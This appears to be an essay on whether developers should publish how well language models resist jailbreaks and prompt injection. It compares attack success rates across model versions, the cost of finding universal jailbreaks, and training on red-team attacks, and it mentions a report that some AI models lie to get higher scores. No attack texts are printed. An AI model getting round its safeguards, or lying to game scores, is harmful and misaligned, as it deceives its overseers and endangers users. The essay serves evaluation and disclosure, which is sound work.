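Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares three Claude models on the same 7,826 harmful requests, using two families of automated jailbreak. The attack success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Fable 5.1 did worst in most categories of harm but slightly better than the others in one. A serious weakness in Opus 4.8 had almost disappeared in both Fable models.

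The size of the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is uncertain. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may have been stronger. Fable 5 also gave no reply to 44% of attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1, and an empty reply can't count as harmful. Among the attempts that drew a reply, the two models were fairly close against one family of attack (9.7% and 12.1%) but far apart against the other (0.7% and 9.5%). A panel of five models judged the replies. Fable 5 ranked safest however many judges had to agree, but Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 swapped ranks when fewer than three had to. Franco considers the direction of the change better supported than its size, which seems right.

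Timm and colleagues reported similarly mixed results for another company's models. Their expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was no better in the other four areas and sometimes worse.

A robustness result therefore applies to one version, and a deployer should treat it as out of date when the developer releases the next. Dhar and colleagues recommend a new EvalCard with each major version or significant round of further training. Fable 5.1 appears from its number to be a minor version, so a developer who updated the card only for major versions might have kept the old figures. Developers would do better to repeat at least a small set of attacks for every release and print the version number beside each result. The same applies when a developer changes a safeguard but not the model.

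### Objections to publishing the figures

Publishing robustness figures helps deployers more than attackers, because few deployers would search for a model's weaknesses themselves. Developers sometimes worry about helping attackers, and a table of success rates by surface does show an attacker where to start. Timm and colleagues also warn that malicious users who fail with one model can try another. But attackers can also find weak models by testing them, and the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 was only $58.

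The objection is stronger for details than for rates. Timm and colleagues published shortened examples and sent the full transcripts privately to the companies affected. An author can do the same with attack texts, and can delay publishing a description like the one about forwarded emails until the developer has reduced the weakness or warned its customers. If the developer can't fix it, a long delay mainly harms deployers, who could have switched the feature off had they known.

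Developers may also train on any test that affects their reputation, until a good score means little. This already happens, sometimes for good reasons. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), OpenAI has trained every release since GPT-5.3 on attacks from GPT-Red, its automated attacker. The training probably makes the models safer, but it also makes their scores against GPT-Red weaker evidence of how they would do against other attackers.

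Keeping the test items private and replacing them regularly helps with this problem. Withholding the figures wouldn't solve it, since a developer can train on a test whether or not it publishes the score. Anthropic says its models never see the 129 browser environments during training, but outsiders can't check such a claim, so it is better if an independent organisation holds the items and runs the test. The card should also state whether the developer trained on attacks from the same source as the test items. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public jailbreaks they collected because they expected companies to have already blocked the exact wording, which suggests that a test made of well-known attack texts will make most models look more robust than they are.

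Small developers have a better case when they object to the cost. Franco's institute abandoned one set of attacks on Fable 5.1 because it was too expensive, and a company with five employees can't hire professional attackers, but it can still run a smaller test. Fifty scenarios with ten attempts each, at 20,000 tokens an attempt, use 10 million input tokens, which cost $50 at an illustrative $5 per million. Output tokens cost extra, and someone would need perhaps a week to write the scenarios and check the results. Such a test can't distinguish a model that fails in 2% of scenarios from one that fails in 4%, but it can easily distinguish either from one that fails in most of them.

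Models differ widely in how well they resist prompt injection. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the company says it funds itself, compares models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica reports that prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nvidia is one of the richest companies in the world, so a lack of money can't explain its model's poor result. Nvidia also helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the tracker's benchmarks, though the result suggests that it received no special treatment.

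A small developer can quote outside results like these, with their dates and conditions, and mark everything else as untested. Dhar and colleagues take this view of EvalCards, which require developers to report the tests they ran but don't prescribe any. They also argue that developers should publish voluntarily because regulators may soon require it. That argument is weaker for robustness, since the EU, California and New York don't currently require developers to give deployers these figures. Writing "untested" takes no effort, and deployers who read it know that the testing still has to be done.

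The most serious objection is that robustness is a property of the whole product. The same model can be safe in an assistant that only reads internal documents and dangerous in one that can send money. Filters, instructions and permissions all affect the outcome. Vladimirova and colleagues make the same point about bias. A product can also be worse than its main model in some respects. When certain safeguards stop a request to Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 takes over, and Anthropic found that this combination behaved slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on some measures. Anthropic still considers the combination safer overall because Opus 4.8 is less capable of causing harm.

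All this is a good reason for deployers to test and document their own products, for instance with a Prompt Card that includes attack results, but not for developers to leave out the model's figures. A deployer building an assistant starts from the bare model and needs those figures to tell how much protection any added safeguards must provide. Only the deployer can then measure how well its own instructions, tools and data hold up against an attacker.
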